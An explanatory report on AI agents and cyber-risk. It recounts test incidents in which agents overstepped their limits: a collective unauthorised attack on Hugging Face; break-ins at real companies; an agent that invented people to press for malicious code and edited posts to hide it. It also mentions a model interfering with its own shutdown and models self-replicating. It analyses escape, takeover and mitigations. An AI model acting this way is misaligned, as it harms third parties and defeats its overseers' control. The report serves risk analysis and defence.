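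The agents generally knew that they were breaking the rules. One wrote: "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." A few held back. One refused to join because it considered the attack malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a real person for access to data. But when the attack began, 533 agents were already using the message board, and more than 90% of them joined in. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

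The details warrant caution. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted every important removal. The records were far too long for people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, did most of the reading. Wijk and colleagues found the model unreliable and can't rule out that it misled them.

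### Break-ins during other tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had entered real systems. Claude's task was to break into a fictional company's network, and it had been told it had no internet access, so it had some reason to think everything it found was part of the exercise. It did have access, because Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the tests, had misunderstood each other.

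The three Claude models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In every run it eventually recognised that the company's systems were real, but it never stopped for that reason. Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. One of these was at a security company, and Mythos 5 stole and used that company's passwords or keys. It had reasoned early on that publishing the software would be wrong on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

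By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic hadn't noticed either until it searched for such incidents, although the earliest dated from April. Other developers may therefore have similar incidents in records they haven't searched.

AISI gave its agents internet access to see what they could do under the conditions a human attacker would have. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times across seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents went beyond what the test called for, taking a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people to press a maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The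 maintainer rejected the code. AISI contained the incident three days after the behaviour began, within about an hour of its security team's alert.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so these counts are weaker evidence of a difference between the models than they appear.

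Anthropic found unauthorised access in about one run in 23,500, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in about one in 12. Neither figure is a general rate at which AI agents misbehave. Anthropic searched many kinds of tests and counted only successful break-ins, whereas AISI used a single difficult challenge and deliberately gave its agents internet access. How often an agent misbehaves seems to depend heavily on the task and on what the agent can access.

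### Zeal, faulty tests or a drive to escape?

An agent with a drive to escape would try to keep running, or to copy itself somewhere its developer couldn't reach, whether or not this helped with its task. Many of OpenAI's agents instead volunteered for experiments that were likely to crash their own runs or make them fail, because the results might help other agents to pass. They broke out of their isolated environment only to beat the test. Anthropic says that Claude didn't copy itself out or deliberately try to escape in any of its cases, and AISI's agents didn't try to break into the institute's other systems.

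This evidence depends partly on what the agents wrote, and an agent could have aims it doesn't write down. But OpenAI's agents wrote openly about cheating, faking records and breaking rules, so it would be odd if they had left out a plan to escape. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

Faulty tests clearly contributed. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond its task. Anthropic thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the instructions had explained which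 systems it could attack.

But better tests wouldn't have been enough. Some of AISI's agents targeted real people even when they had the instructions needed to solve the challenge properly, and Opus 4.7 continued after recognising a real company. OpenAI also found that agents increasingly probed forbidden parts of their environment during one of the training runs behind its research model. Training sometimes rewarded this, because an agent that found a forbidden shortcut still completed the task.

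Overzealous pursuit of a task, usually triggered by faulty tests, therefore seems to be the best explanation. It doesn't fully explain why some agents sacrificed their own chances for others. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate when they had a tool for it, and suspects that they carried the habit over when they were supposed to work alone.

Whether an agent is overzealous about its task or wants to escape makes little difference to the victim, but it matters more for predicting what will happen next. If agents resist people only while a task is unfinished, the danger will grow as companies give them longer and more important tasks.

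### Do newer models behave better?

In Anthropic's three incidents, only the newest model stopped when it recognised that its target was real. Anthropic sees this as a hopeful sign but warns that three uncontrolled cases can't establish a trend.

A simulated test by AISI suggests the opposite for OpenAI's models. In September 2026, The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* reported the results for a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's filters against dangerous hacking switched off. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or suppliers they trust. Without being asked, Astra completed such an attack on targets outside its assigned task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

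That is more than a fourfold increase, but Astra wasn't necessarily four times as willing to break the rules. The figures count completed attacks, so a more skilful model would score higher even if it tried no more often, and Astra is a much better hacker than Sol in Irregular's tests. AISI's test was also entirely simulated, and a model might behave differently if it suspected this. The figures don't apply to the public version of Astra, which has its filters on. Still, a developer can't assume that a more skilful model will behave better.

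### A failure of control or a lapse in testing?

On one reading, the attack on Hugging Face was the first real failure of control over AI agents. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, and describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Hundreds of agents spent days on a project that their developer hadn't chosen and didn't know about. Hugging Face locked them out a week before the developer realised what had happened.

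On the other reading, it was a security lapse in testing, and people contained it. In its technical report, OpenAI calls it an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that led other agents astray. The agents also lacked the safeguards OpenAI gives its customers. In later trials, the software and instructions around its commercial products could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Anthropic likewise thinks its own incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

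The safeguards are reassuring about ordinary use, but less so about AI companies' own research. OpenAI ran the trials itself after the attack and describes some of the results as preliminary. Even a hundredfold reduction would leave seven of 700 attackers, although seven might never have found each other. Developers also have to test new models before knowing how dangerous the models are, often with the safeguards off. A lapse in testing can therefore expose the public to the most capable models when they have the fewest restraints.

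The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement before anyone knew that OpenAI's models were behind it. That makes it hard to believe that this attack, the main case, was a publicity stunt. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators had wondered whether the incidents were stunts to show off powerful products. Another law firm, Lowenstein Sandler, says more sensibly that the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures don't establish an industry pattern but do show that the risk is no longer hypothetical.

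Both readings are partly right, because OpenAI could no longer watch its agents but could still stop them. Once its staff understood what was happening, they ended the tests, deleted the accounts that agents had created and shut down the research model. On Stix and colleagues' scale, the attack would probably be only a deviation, since nothing in the published accounts suggests damage anywhere near their threshold for loss of control.

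The incidents support some premises of the argument linking computer security to control of AI better than others. OpenAI's agents found and used previously unknown flaws, which is strong evidence that AI models are acquiring the skill to break the software that restrains them. Anthropic's cases add little to this evidence because Claude used only basic techniques. The attack by OpenAI's agents also confirms that developers depend on software to watch and confine their agents. But it shows that developers can keep some control even after agents break some of that software, since OpenAI's staff could still remove agents that had administrator rights inside the company.

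The most disputed premise is that some AI system will use its skill against the people in charge of it. Before July, much of the evidence came from laboratory trials, such as those in which o3 interfered with its own shutdown. There is now a real case, in which agents took over parts of their developer's systems. But they did it to pass a test, and no one has yet seen an agent make a sustained effort to stay out of human control after its task ended.

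None of the three organisations' accounts describes damage to medical or industrial equipment, so they provide no direct evidence about mass deaths. But the agents didn't choose their victims with safety in mind. Opus 4.7 attacked a company because of its name, and a hospital could have had the same name. OpenAI's agents crashed a shared service by using it too much, which interrupted research. An agent that was only collecting information from a hospital could accidentally cause a similar crash and delay treatment.

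## Could a cyber-capable AI survive outside human control and cause mass deaths?

An AI could in principle survive outside human control and cause mass deaths, but nobody has shown that today's AI agents can do it. In simplified tests, AI models have broken into computers and launched working copies of themselves there. There is no evidence that any agent could keep this up for months while people tried to remove it. Mass deaths seem most plausible if a state built the agent to attack infrastructure, or if the agent disabled hospitals as it spread.

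In the usual account, an escaped agent has to do everything in this table before it can kill many people.

| What the agent has to do | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Keep running on machines its developer doesn't control | Models have done this in simplified tests |
| Pay for or seize computing power | Researchers have run a model on cheap household devices, but nobody has reported an agent that supported itself |
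| Keep a stable aim | Agents have pursued a goal together for days, but not for months |
| Withstand efforts to stop it | Conjecture, though networks of hijacked devices have survived police action for years |
| Reach systems on which lives depend | Models have reached simulated industrial controls, and attackers have aimed AI-written scripts at real ones |

The whole sequence can't be more likely than its least likely step. But the same hacking skill would help an agent seize computers, avoid removal and reach industrial equipment, so an agent that managed one of these would be more likely to manage the others.

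### How people might lose control

People could lose control of a hacking agent through misalignment, hostile takeover or interaction among agents. For example, if a state ordered a misaligned agent to disrupt an enemy's military network, the agent might also spread into civilian hospitals. In a hostile takeover, an enemy breaks into the channel that carries the agent's orders and turns the agent against its owner, who loses control of it, possibly to the enemy.

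Interactions between agents are harder to foresee, because each agent can work as its designer intended while the group does something nobody wanted. Anthropic tested this with three copies of a Claude model, each assigned to convert a shared program into a different programming language. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* reports that the agents attacked each other with software that copies itself. The researchers set up the conflict, so the test doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary work.

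### Finding computers to run on

Ordinary malicious software costs its makers almost nothing once it is on a victim's computer. But an AI agent needs a lot of computing power to do anything, so it has to keep finding more. An agent that can obtain this power, and any money it needs, without its operator's help is called self-sustaining.

Palisade Research tested whether AI agents could copy themselves through a network when told to. Some models hacked vulnerable machines, copied their own weights onto them and launched copies that could continue the attack, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared such test environments to "soft jelly". He thinks the results might look far less frightening on a company network with even moderate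 monitoring.

Outside a test, an agent could try to rent computers. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, suggests in Hürriyet Daily News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* that an agent could find a way to run on a cloud company's machines. Its developer could then no longer switch it off, and the people paying for the machines might not know it was there.

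Renting chips is expensive, however. If a capable copy needed eight chips at $3 an hour each, it would cost about $580 a day, or $210,000 a year, and it would stop when the money ran out. This is the main reason to expect early escaped agents to run out of money before they did much damage. An agent that was very good at stealing could afford it, though. North Korean hackers stole more than $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, enough to run about 9,500 such copies for a year.

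An agent might avoid the cost by hijacking cheap devices. Criminals already do this to build botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices that one group controls. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes Anthropic's experiments with this idea. The researchers ran a model with about 25 billion parameters (learned numbers) by splitting it across 15 Android TV boxes that cost around $55 each, according to TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says*. A smaller model, with 9 billion parameters, got itself or another model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware.

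Running on a device is easier for a model than breaking into it and moving on to the next. In Anthropic's simplified tests, only GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to catch up by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that the researchers had removed some security measures and did not show a model replicating through commercial data centres.

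Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's post, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). His criticism is fair if people take the experiments as proof of an immediate crisis. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, also considers the threat less novel than it seems. However, a program that could work out for itself how to use an unfamiliar device would be new.

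Models small enough to run on household devices such as TV boxes are also much weaker hackers than the most capable models, and they run slowly. The most capable models need specialised chips, which are mostly in data centres, where whoever pays the bill may notice unauthorised use. An escaped agent would become much more dangerous if small models improved enough to match the most capable ones at hacking, or if it learned to take over data-centre chips without anyone noticing.

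### Would it spread faster than people could remove it?

A simple model shows what survival depends on. Suppose each copy founds *b* new copies a day, and people shut down a fraction *d* of the copies each day. The number of copies after *t* days is then:

copies = starting copies × e^((b − d) × t)

The population grows only if *b/d* is above 1. The average copy lives for 1/*d* days, so *b/d* is the number of new copies that a typical copy founds before someone removes it. If each copy founds one new copy every ten days (*b* = 0.1), 1,000 copies would develop like this:

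| Average life of a copy | b/d | Copies after 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 8 days | 0.8 | About 100 |
| 10 days | 1.0 | About 1,000 |
| 15 days | 1.5 | About 20,000 |

A modest difference in how fast defenders work therefore decides whether the population dies out or grows exponentially. To make it die out, they must keep the average copy's life below ten days, but they don't have to remove every copy at once. An agent that copied itself faster would leave them less time. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to double in days. If it doubled every three days when nobody interfered, *b* would be about 0.23, and defenders would have to keep the average life below about four days.

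The average lifetime can mislead defenders because a few long-lived copies raise it so much. Suppose 95% of copies last 5 days, but 5% land in neglected networks and last 300 days. The average is then almost 20 days, and if *b* is 0.1, the population grows even though defenders remove nearly every copy within a week.

The model also leaves out luck. A single copy with a *b/d* of 1.5 still has a two-in-three chance of dying out with all its descendants, because someone may find the first few copies before they spread. With ten independent copies at the start, the chance that all of them and their descendants die out falls to about 2%. An escape that people notice within hours is therefore far less dangerous than one they notice after a week.

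In reality, *b* and *d* would also change. The agent would run out of easy victims, and a fix for one flaw could remove thousands of copies at once. But an agent that found new flaws could speed up again. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, quotes research on an AI worm, an agent that copies itself from machine to machine. Its individual break-ins were fragile, but the worm kept going because many copies were trying at the same time.

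An agent can't easily spread quickly and stay hidden. TechRadar reports that a replicator would send files of several gigabytes to each newly infected device and create unusual traffic between machines. If it copied itself less often to avoid attention, *d* would fall, but so would *b*. A copy that needs many devices is also fragile. If it needs all 15 TV boxes, and each has an independent 5% chance of going offline on a given day, there is only a 46% chance that they all stay online that day. The copy could keep spare pieces on other boxes, but it would have to hijack more of them.

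### Staying out of control

An agent that survives may not stay dangerous. Its behaviour depends on its instructions, its notes and what it reads, all of which can change over months. Copies might start working against each other, or a stranger might take one over by feeding it false instructions. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face stopped for no known reason.

Drift wouldn't always help people, though. If copies pass on their notes and instructions, the ones that put the most effort into spreading will leave the most descendants. After many generations, the population could be better at spreading than the original agent, even if no copy still had the original aim. This is conjecture, because nobody has watched a population of agents in real networks for that long.

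The evidence on whether an escaped AI agent could withstand removal comes from human criminals. Some large botnets have stayed active for years despite police action, and illegal online markets have reappeared within months of a shutdown. Police in one country can't seize a machine in another without help. But people rebuild these botnets and markets, whereas an escaped agent would have to do that work itself.

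Even a self-sustaining agent might remain a nuisance that police and security companies kept in check. It would be harder to contain if it found somewhere safe to run. Scam centres in Myanmar pay local militias for protection, and an agent posing as a human gang might buy the same protection. It would need to be very good at negotiating and deceiving people as well as hacking, so this is among the most speculative parts of the argument.

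### When could such an agent appear?

One rough way to estimate when agents could match a criminal syndicate (OC3) is to ask when they will be able to do a month of expert work, about 192 hours, without help. A syndicate might put ten hackers, several months and up to $1 million into one operation, so an agent would need to do at least that month of work on its own to match it.

METR estimated that GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, could complete software tasks that take a person about 6.6 hours, half the time. AISI's comparable figure for hacking tasks in mid-2025 was about 1.3 hours. The older growth rates give dates between 2028 and 2030. AISI's later estimate of a doubling every 4.7 months brings both dates forward:

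| Starting point | Doubling time | When agents reach one month of work |
|---|---|---|
| Software, 6.6 hours | 7 months | Late 2028 |
| Software, 6.6 hours | 4.7 months | Late 2027 |
| Hacking, 1.3 hours | 8 months | Spring 2030 |
| Hacking, 1.3 hours | 4.7 months | Spring 2028 |

The 4.7-month figure comes from hacking tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Applying it to software tasks, or to tasks that models complete only half the time, is a simplification. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since beaten even that trend, so the original range of 2028 to 2030 looks too late for this milestone.

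But a self-sustaining agent might arrive well after the milestone. A 50% success rate isn't enough for steps where one mistake gives the agent away. At an 80% success rate, GPT-5.2 could manage only 55 minutes of work, which would move the late-2027 date to the end of 2028. The date would also depend on whichever necessary skill improves slowest. In Irregular's tests, Astra was hardly better than its predecessor at evading detection.

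### Could a swarm take over the internet within a year?

Amodei thinks the danger could come sooner. On 12 September 2026 he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the AI industry to slow down, as Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the whole internet with a persistent botnet. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars but did not estimate deaths.

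His reasoning starts with the Hugging Face attack. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* quotes him as writing that the agents acted as a "fanatically devoted collective". They attacked targets unrelated to their task and sacrificed themselves for the group. He thinks an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could have caused a catastrophe. He also points to milder incidents at other companies, including his own, and to the accelerating improvement in AI capabilities.

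Many security experts were unconvinced. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify said that taking over the entire internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive (Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*). Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told CBS News in *Could AI really take over the internet?* that the variety of equipment on the internet helps defend it, because it has no central switch or single operating system to attack.

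They are probably right about the entire internet, but a much smaller takeover could still be deadly. CrowdStrike's faulty update hit less than 1% of Windows computers and disrupted a third of the American hospitals that researchers checked. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that agents could have a global effect by compromising only a few widely used software suppliers.

The objection about computing power is better. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute said that a swarm has a "leash" that ordinary botnets lack. If the agents use a commercial model, its developer can cut them off. If they use an open-weight model, someone has to pay for the computers. The agents might avoid both limits by running on hijacked household devices, but Zhou and Freeman's experiments suggest that they would then be slow and not very capable.

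A swarm that has to find its own computers therefore seems unlikely to take over much of the internet by September 2027. The danger from a swarm that still runs on its developer's machines, as OpenAI's did in July, is harder to dismiss. Such a swarm doesn't have to pay for anything, and it can use the company's best model. It would last only until the developer noticed, but OpenAI took days to understand what its agents were doing. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Geo News that the likelihood of autonomous spread in general isn't zero, but that nobody yet knows what it is.

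### Weapons that are built to last

A military might have a reason to build an agent that spreads and resists removal, though an AI company has none. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) argues that such weapons are a credible route to catastrophe and will almost certainly arrive long before superintelligent AI. Dubber and Lazar knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous one.

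Their technical argument is that in 2025 AI tools could already carry out nearly every stage of an attack on their own, but there was no reliable way to join the tools together and decide how to strike. AISI's later test, in which one model worked its way to simulated industrial controls, suggests that this obstacle is shrinking.

States also have a motive to aim these agents at civilians, because they can pressure each other by threatening to cut off electricity, fuel or water. Dubber and Lazar think a small state might want a "cyber dead hand", which would retaliate on its own if an enemy destroyed the government or cut the country off from the internet. Fear of falling behind could lead states to deploy such agents before testing them properly.

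Unlike a rogue drone, which eventually runs out of fuel, a rogue software agent can copy itself. It could also split itself across machines in several countries and replace lost pieces from spares, so defenders would have to find every piece to be sure they had stopped it. Dubber and Lazar admit that slow connections between distant machines would limit such an agent. They reject the objection that its traffic would reveal it, because thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from large organisations without being detected promptly. The comparison is imperfect because a thief moves the data once, while a model split across many machines has to keep sending data for as long as it runs.

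States have good reasons to keep such a weapon under control. If it spreads too far, it can hit allies, provoke retaliation and give enemies a copy to study. Designers can build in an expiry date, as Stuxnet's did, or a kill switch, a way to disable the software after its release. WannaCry stopped spreading when Marcus Hutchins registered a web address that the software checked before it ran. In 2023 someone sent a command that disabled most of Mozi, a large botnet of household devices.

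But a kill switch is also a weakness. A stranger triggered WannaCry's, and a military wouldn't want outsiders to be able to disable its weapon. A designer can protect the switch with a secret key, but an enemy might steal the key, and an agent that can change its own software might remove the switch. A dead hand creates a worse problem because it has to work after its government has gone silent. It might attack when it loses contact with its operators, whereas an ordinary weapon can shut down.

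States don't always prioritize control either, as NotPetya suggests. Some hire contractors who get less supervision than a military unit and may use the same tools for private profit.

Military agents may not be the most likely to escape. The documented break-ins of 2026 all came from tests of AI companies' models, although a military might keep its own accidents secret. The experts who spoke to Live Science were more worried about criminals. But unlike other agents, a military agent might already have the persistence, targets and orders to cause mass deaths when it escaped.

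### A lockout without an escape

RAND has described how an AI could lead to disaster without ever leaving the system where people put it. In this scenario, an AI that defends a network locks the administrators out of the systems it is supposed to protect.

This could happen because a defensive AI can only stop an intruder within seconds if it can block accounts, change passwords and disconnect machines without asking anyone. Suppose hackers steal an administrator's password during an attack on a power company. The AI blocks all the administrators because it can't tell which of them are genuine. When staff try to switch it off, it treats this as an attempt to disable the defences and blocks them too.

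The AI already has computing power and access, so it doesn't need to steal money or copy itself elsewhere. Staff can still go to the building and cut the power, but the equipment they need may depend on the same computers. A hospital might lose access to its patient records until someone rebuilt the network. At a power company, the lockout could delay engineers trying to end a blackout.

No known case matches this scenario, and a lockout at one company would probably kill few people. The danger is greater if many hospitals or utilities use the same product, because one mistake could lock out all their administrators at once.

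### Why would it kill anyone?

An escaped agent could cause deaths without intending to. To get more computing power, it might take over hospital computers because they are often poorly protected, and slow down or crash the systems that doctors use. If it disrupted a third of American hospitals for weeks, as a ransomware attack might, it could kill roughly 1,100 older inpatients and an unknown number of others. Removing the agent could cause some of the harm, since staff may have to take a hospital's network offline to do it.

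An agent might also kill people to stop them from interfering, for example by disabling the communications they needed to coordinate a shutdown. There is little evidence for this. OpenAI's o3 interfered with its own shutdown in laboratory trials, but harming people to prevent a shutdown would be far more extreme.

An agent trying to keep running would also have a practical reason not to destroy too much. Its computers need electricity, internet connections and people to repair them. A week-long blackout affecting 100 million people would eventually shut down most of the agent's copies in the area. This dependence protects people less if the agent has many copies elsewhere or misjudges the consequences.

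An agent that is following orders to attack a power grid has no such reason to hold back. It also doesn't need an income or a plan for surviving the next year. If its operators had already placed it inside the target's networks, it might need only hours to cut the power, and then a week or so of access to stop engineers from restoring it. During that week, its government could lose the ability to call it off, or could collapse in the war that prompted the attack. The agent would still have to overcome the same technical obstacles as human attackers.

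## What would lower the risk, and at what cost?

Measures that keep essential services running after their computers fail are the most likely to prevent mass deaths. They work against human attackers, AI agents and accidents, but they cost money for staff and equipment that are idle most of the time. AI now finds software flaws much faster than people can fix them. AI developers can keep dangerous abilities away from most attackers temporarily, probably for months. Current laws mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and don't set a level of safety that a model must reach.

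This table starts with the measures closest to the victim and works back to the AI developer. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Measure | Helps against people using AI? | Helps against an AI out of control? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run services by hand and recover quickly | Yes | Yes | Staff, practice and idle equipment |
| Find and fix software flaws | Yes | Yes | Programmers' time, and outages from bad updates |
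| Restrict access to hacking abilities | Yes, for months | A little | Fewer defenders get the tools |
| Guard model weights and isolate tests | Yes | Yes | Slower research and less realistic tests |
| Pause training or testing | A little | Yes | Lost time against rivals |

### Keeping people alive without the computers

A relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, whether the dangerous command came from a criminal, a spy agency or an escaped AI agent. It works even if nobody has identified the attacker or knows what an AI system is trying to do. Measures like this also help with storms and faulty equipment, which makes the cost easier to justify.

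A network failure on 13 November 2026 showed the value of a fallback in American air traffic control. It disrupted 17 of the country's 22 regional control centres while about 3,500 aircraft were in the air. Controllers and pilots brought them down safely using the radio and radar links that still worked, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. But this was an accident, and an attacker might have targeted the remaining links too.

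Ukrainian engineers shortened the blackouts of 2015 and 2016 partly by operating equipment by hand. A utility can do this only if it keeps enough people who know how. Staffing one post round the clock takes about five full-time workers, so 50 substations would need about 250. Training existing staff and calling them out in an emergency is much cheaper, but they have to practise. The skill is easy to lose, because skipping practice saves a company money in any year when nothing goes wrong.

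Safety devices that no computer controls are fairly cheap to include in a new plant. They cost more to add to an old one, because the owner may have to stop production. They are the best protection against explosions and toxic leaks, but they don't help people who lose electricity or medical care.

Spare transformers would shorten a blackout that involved physical damage. Suppose 100 large spares cost $10 million each and last 40 years. That is $1 billion, or $25 million a year before storage and maintenance. If they saved $50 billion in an attack like the one GovAI describes, they would be worth that price as long as such an attack had at least a 1 in 2,000 chance of happening each year. But large transformers differ, so a spare may fit only some of the sites that need one.

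Spares also wouldn't help if the equipment survived but hackers kept disrupting the controls. Operators would then need clean copies of their software, stored where an intruder can't reach them, and practice restarting the grid from the few power stations that can start without outside power.

Many companies and agencies would have to cooperate in the restart, perhaps without phones or email. In the United States, the existing forum for a national cyber emergency is informal, and the private companies that own most infrastructure usually don't have to cooperate with the government. CSIS recommends a physical operations centre where agencies would work side by side. The building would be fairly cheap, but CSIS also wants the lead agency to have more authority over the others, which would probably be harder to agree on.

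Hospitals need printed forms, a recent offline copy of patient records and staff who have practised working without computers. When a Microsoft outage affected British hospitals in November 2026, some staff switched to paper, but hospitals still cancelled some operations and the outage disrupted urgent cancer referrals, according to International Business Times Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026).

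Nobody has measured how many lives better preparation would save. An attack on a third of American hospitals might kill roughly 1,100 older inpatients. If better preparation prevented a quarter of those deaths, it would save about 270 people. Preparation mainly takes staff time that hospitals could otherwise spend on patients.

The measures above would do little to prevent a nuclear war started by mistake. Governments can reduce that risk with independent warning sensors, reliable hotlines and agreements not to hack networks linked to nuclear forces. Such agreements would be hard to verify.

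### AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

Fixing software flaws helps keep out both human attackers and AI agents. In April 2026 Anthropic began giving selected defenders early access to its Mythos Preview model so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers used them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists partners such as Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use of the model. The model found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

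Much of the work concerns open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Small groups of maintainers, many of them volunteers, look after it. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found there:

| Stage reached by 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
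| Reported to maintainers, including 3,225 without an outside check | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed 629, or about 12%, of the flaws Anthropic had reported. Even if they made all those fixes in the seven months after the project began, the rest would take about four more years at that pace. Anthropic says human checking limits how many flaws it can report, so the backlog could grow a great deal.

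Critics think the project has achieved less than these figures suggest. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic's higher figure includes fixes that maintainers released without replying to Anthropic's reports, which may explain part of the difference. The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in June that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it wouldn't release (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*).

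False alarms also use up maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the common data-transfer tool curl, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and concluded that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). That means at most 44% were valid, far below the 94% that outside firms confirmed, perhaps because nobody had checked the curl reports first.

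Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations, much less than its $100 million in free use of the model. Defenders can use the model to write fixes as well as find flaws. But if there are too few people to check the results, paying more maintainers would probably help more than finding another 10,000 flaws.

Owners also leave many fixes uninstalled. Some lack staff or money, but the Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI* also mentions systems that their owners have forgotten and medical devices that regulations make hard to update.

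The Center for AI Safety suggests relying less on individual owners for security and having internet providers and cloud companies block common attacks on all their customers' systems. It credits firewalls, which filter network traffic, with making self-spreading programs such as Conficker rare. This approach could protect a small waterworks that can't keep up with security fixes, though the provider might block legitimate traffic by mistake.

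### Did rushed fixes cause the November outages?

In November 2026, several American institutions suffered serious computer failures within days of each other. Singh, in *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities*, quotes Senator Mark Warner, who said organisations seemed to be rushing to fix flaws because AI had made them easier to find. Later findings support that explanation for only one of the three best-known outages:

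| Outage | Effect | Explanation so far | Rushed security fix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 12–13 November | Email failed for almost 24 hours, with problems in more than 70 countries | Extra traffic triggered a hidden defect from a July update | No |
| US air traffic control, 13 November | Flights stopped taking off nationwide for about four and a half hours | A technician's faulty installation of a router | No |
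| National Security Agency (NSA), 17 November | Its network partly failed for a time | Fixes for a flaw that AI had found | Probably |

Microsoft had introduced the defect in a fix for its own servers. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that the company rolled out the fix over several weeks and used it for more than three months without trouble. Its tests missed the defect partly because they focused on less powerful machines. The head of the Federal Aviation Administration, which runs air traffic control, told Congress, "We had a bad installation", according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026).

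The NSA said only that its network had problems during routine maintenance. But Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the problems on fixes for a flaw in the programming language PHP, according to Cyprus Mail's *NSA hit by outage as US tech disruptions mount* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also linked recent problems at banks to security updates, according to IANS's *Race to fix AI-exposed security flaws risks more outages, warns Microsoft*.

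The number of fixes is better evidence of strain. Microsoft's monthly batch grew from about 200 in June to more than 1,200 in November, according to TechRadar's *'You do increase the risk of something going wrong'* (2026). In CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), Microsoft president Brad Smith says that companies working at this pace have less time to test their changes, and that people should expect more failures in the coming months.

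An urgent security fix can itself cause an outage. In December 2025 Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, changed a security tool to protect customers from a newly discovered flaw. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the change went to its data centres around the world at once, and 28% of the applications it served stopped working for about 25 minutes.

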